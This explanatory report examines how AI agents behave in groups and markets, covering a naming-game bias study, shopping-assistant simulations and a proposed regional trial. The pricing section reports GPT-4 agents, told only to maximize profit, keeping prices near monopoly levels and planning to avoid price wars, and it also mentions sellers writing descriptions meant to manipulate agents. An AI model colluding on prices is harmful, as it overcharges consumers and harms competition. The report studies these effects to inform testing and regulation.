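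The usual test for bias, in which a model with an empty memory makes a choice, would have missed this. Ashery and colleagues found the cause by testing a single copy with prepared histories, so it could be detected without running a group. But there are many histories to test. With two letters, each interaction has four possible outcomes, so there are 1,024 (4⁵) possible histories of five interactions. With ten letters, there are ten billion (100⁵). Running the group shows which of these histories occur and whether they matter.

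Ashery and colleagues then added copies that always used the rejected letter. The share needed to overturn the group's choice ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2, and also depended on which letter the group had adopted. A result for one model may therefore be a poor guide to its successor. The letters were harmless and the models are now old, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but does not estimate how common it is.

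### Pricing agents that avoid competing

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) picked GPT-4, the model that had done best at setting prices as the only seller in a market. They then had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds, in 21 runs for each of two sets of instructions. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit. Its instructions were to maximize its firm's long-run profit, with no suggestion to cooperate. The agents could communicate only through the prices they set.

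The demand formula in the paper shows what was at stake. If a product costs 1 to make, the two firms' profits per round are:

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (competition) | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92 (as one monopolist would) | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| First charges 1.66, second charges 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

At the monopoly price, either firm can earn more for a round by undercutting the other, so competition normally brings prices down. But the agents kept prices above the competitive level under both sets of instructions. Profits came close to the monopoly level under the set that repeated the goal of maximizing profit. Prices were lower under the other set, which included a statement that lower prices usually sell more units.

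The agents wrote plans for the next round, and some included warnings against starting a price war. When Fish and colleagues inserted such a warning into an agent's plan, the agent set higher prices, so the warnings at least partly caused the agents' high prices. The August 2026 version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

Testing a single pricing agent did not reveal the overcharging, which appeared only when two such agents were paired. The researchers had chosen GPT-4 because it performed well as a lone seller. Earlier pricing algorithms could also learn to keep prices high, but *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that they often needed long training and that competitors might exploit them. Agents that work from plain instructions do not need long training.

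*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Evaluating the software at one station while its rival went without it would therefore have shown no effect on margins. The paper also notes that theory and laboratory experiments suggest collusion is harder with more firms, so results for pairs may exaggerate the danger in markets with many firms.

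### Shopping assistants and sellers who respond

*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) comes closest to evaluating the whole market, although its market is simulated. Language models play 200 car renters, the assistants given to half of them, and six rental companies. The companies charge about $70 a day and make up their losses with two fees. One is for returning the car without enough fuel, which only the renter can avoid. The other is for an optional extra that the company adds by default and an assistant can cancel online.

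Huang and Xiao first tested the assistant by itself. Someone cancelled the extra in time in 97% of rentals with the assistant, compared with 36% without it. They then ran copies of the market with and without assistants, letting companies change their prices and fees in some copies but not in others.

Renters with assistants saved $13.70 a day when companies could not respond, but only $8.70 when the companies could. The companies responded by raising the daily rate by $4.40 and reducing the fees. About $3.70 of the remaining saving was unrelated to fees. It arose because renters without assistants sometimes failed to book any car and had to take taxis, while the assistants almost always booked one.

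People without assistants could have lost from this, since they pay the higher rate too. Huang and Xiao had put the measured behaviour of renters and assistants into a simple rule-based market and forecast that people without assistants would pay $3.60 more a day. In the full simulation, they paid $0.40 more (95% interval −$0.60 to $1.30). The forecast from single-agent measurements was right about the direction of price changes but greatly overestimated the harm to people without assistants. That harm also depended on which models played the sellers.

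The number of markets also mattered. In the first ten, bystanders paid $1.71 more (give or take $1.61), and a researcher who stopped there would have reported a harm. In the next twenty, they paid $0.28 less (give or take $1.14), and the full set of thirty does not support that finding.

None of these figures is an estimate for real car hire. The simulated renters read the small print on 82.5% of days, whereas field research found that between 0.1% and 1% of shoppers open a licence agreement. People who never read the terms might gain more from an assistant, and sellers would then have more to win back.

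### How agents resemble recommenders and how they differ

Three problems from recommender systems carry over to agents. An agent that learns from sales or votes creates a feedback loop, just as a ranker does when it learns from clicks. Sellers adapt to agents the way creators adapt to a ranking. And one person's agent can affect people who don't have one, as it did when a stronger negotiator took money from a weaker one. Lerman argues that research on these dynamics is becoming more urgent as AI systems move from recommending things to taking part in social life.

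Other features make agents riskier than recommenders. A recommender affects the world only if people follow its recommendations, and many don't. An agent with authority to buy makes the purchase itself, so nobody can reject a bad choice first. Copies of one model may also make the same error everywhere, while human shoppers make many different ones.

Agents are easier to study than people in some respects. They can leave a record of the offers they received and turned down, whereas a click log shows little of what a person considered. The record does not prove why an agent acted, but researchers can test an explanation by editing the agent's plan and running the agent again. They can also fill a test market with thousands of copies of the agent that a company intends to release. They still have to simulate the people, sellers and rival agents around those copies, so the test market is only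 as realistic as those simulations.

### A trial of a shopping agent

Suppose a company wants to release a shopping agent in a country with 400 shopping regions. The agent compares offers from local shops, restaurants and tradespeople, and pays for the one it selects. The company should first test the agent alone, because these tests are inexpensive and an agent that buys the wrong item should not be released. The tests should include offers in different orders, long lists of sellers and varied histories, because the experiments revealed hidden biases under those conditions.

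Next, the company would test copies of the agent in a market with simulated sellers. It would run the test both with sellers who can change their prices and with sellers who cannot, and repeat it with different models playing the sellers. If the results depend heavily on which model is used, the test cannot predict what real sellers will do, and the company can find out only by running a trial.

For the trial, the company releases the agent in 20 randomly chosen regions, 5% of the total. Releasing it across whole regions gives local sellers a reason to respond to it.

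| Regions | Shoppers offered the agent, months 1–6 | Shoppers offered the agent, months 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | None |
| 5 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 60% | None |
| 380 | None | None |

Before the trial begins, the company should publish the outcomes it will measure, the results it expects and the results that would make it stop. Otherwise, it could choose afterwards to report the outcomes that look best. The main outcome could be the total price, including fees, of a fixed basket of goods and services for people without the agent. Others could be the price that users pay, the share of trade going to the largest sellers, the number of small sellers that close and the rate of returned goods. The company might commit to halting the release if prices for people without the agent rise by more than 2%.

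An evaluation needs regions with a high share of users and regions with a low share, because effects may appear only when adoption is high, as the change in German petrol stations' margins did. Users and non-users in the same region face the same sellers, so the useful comparisons are between non-users in regions with many agents, few agents and none.

Withdrawing the agent from half the regions tests whether its effects persist. Switching X's ranking off did not reverse the effect of switching it on, and an agent's effects could also persist after it is withdrawn. Sellers who have raised their basic prices might keep them high, and shops that have closed probably won't reopen.

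To track sellers' responses, the company can send the same test requests to sellers in all 400 regions every week, sometimes as an agent and sometimes as an ordinary customer. This would show whether sellers charge agents more, answer them faster, move costs into fees or write descriptions meant to manipulate them. The agents' own records can only supplement these requests, because those records don't show what happens to people without agents.

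### What the trial would cost and miss

The trial would have limited precision despite covering perhaps a million shoppers. If the change in basket prices over six months has a standard deviation of 3% across regions, comparing the 20 regions with the other 380 would detect an average difference of about 1.9% four times in five. Comparing the ten regions with many agents to the ten with few would detect a difference that often only if it were at least about 3.8%.

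For a daily bill of $100, Huang and Xiao's simple model forecast a 3.6% burden on bystanders, while their full simulation produced a burden of 0.4%. The trial would probably detect a 3.6% burden if it appeared in all 20 regions, but would almost always miss one of 0.4%. Halving the smallest difference the trial can detect would take about four times as many regions, or a fifth of the country.

The trial has a more serious blind spot for sellers with one national price. An average of 35% of shoppers in 5% of regions could have the agent, which is less than 2% of a national chain's customers. In the example of three sellers, a faster system became worthwhile only when 21% of customers had the agent. The chain would therefore have no reason to respond during the trial but might respond strongly after a national release. This makes the trial much more informative about restaurants and plumbers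 than about airlines or large online shops. Studying sellers with national prices would require test markets or trials in whole countries.

The regional trial's results would also take a year to arrive, and the company may have replaced the model by then. The naming game shows that groups of related models can behave very differently, so the results may not apply to the new model. The company could run each new version in the test market and repeat the regional trial only if the test-market results changed markedly. Rival companies may also release their own agents in the comparison regions, which would shrink the measured difference.

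The trial would also harm some people. Some users would lose a service they had come to rely on, and non-users could pay higher prices without having agreed to take part. If the agent is good, everyone in the other 380 regions goes without it for a year. For a product with few users or easily reversed effects, the single-agent tests and a test market may be enough. The case for a regional trial is strongest when adoption could be fast, sellers have much to gain from responding, and the damage would be hard to undo.

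### What European law already requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires some companies to assess their effects on society. According to Eurochild, a network that campaigns for children's rights, the risk management rules in Articles 34 and 35 apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Watolla (2026) explains in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* that these companies must identify, assess and mitigate "systemic risks" and report on their efforts every year. A board of national regulators works with the European Commission to publish an annual overview.

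*Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) reports that platforms such as TikTok, Amazon and Meta published their first assessments and outside audits in late 2024. The regulators' first overview followed on 18 November 2025. *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (UKE, 2025), a summary by Poland's communications regulator, lists illegal content, dangerous or counterfeit products and risks to children among the overview's subjects. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online* adds mental health and the impact of generative AI. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) published a second overview on 1 July 2026.

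Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms* reports that the first overview of these risks relied on data from the platforms and described their risk management as generally effective. Such an overview is useful for deciding which outcomes to measure. But to know whether a safeguard works, regulators need to compare outcomes with and without it, and a platform's own description of its safeguards does not provide that comparison. Regional trials could provide it if platforms included the results in their yearly assessments.

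The Act's size threshold would also exclude a shopping agent with ten million users, even if those users made up most of the customers in some local markets.
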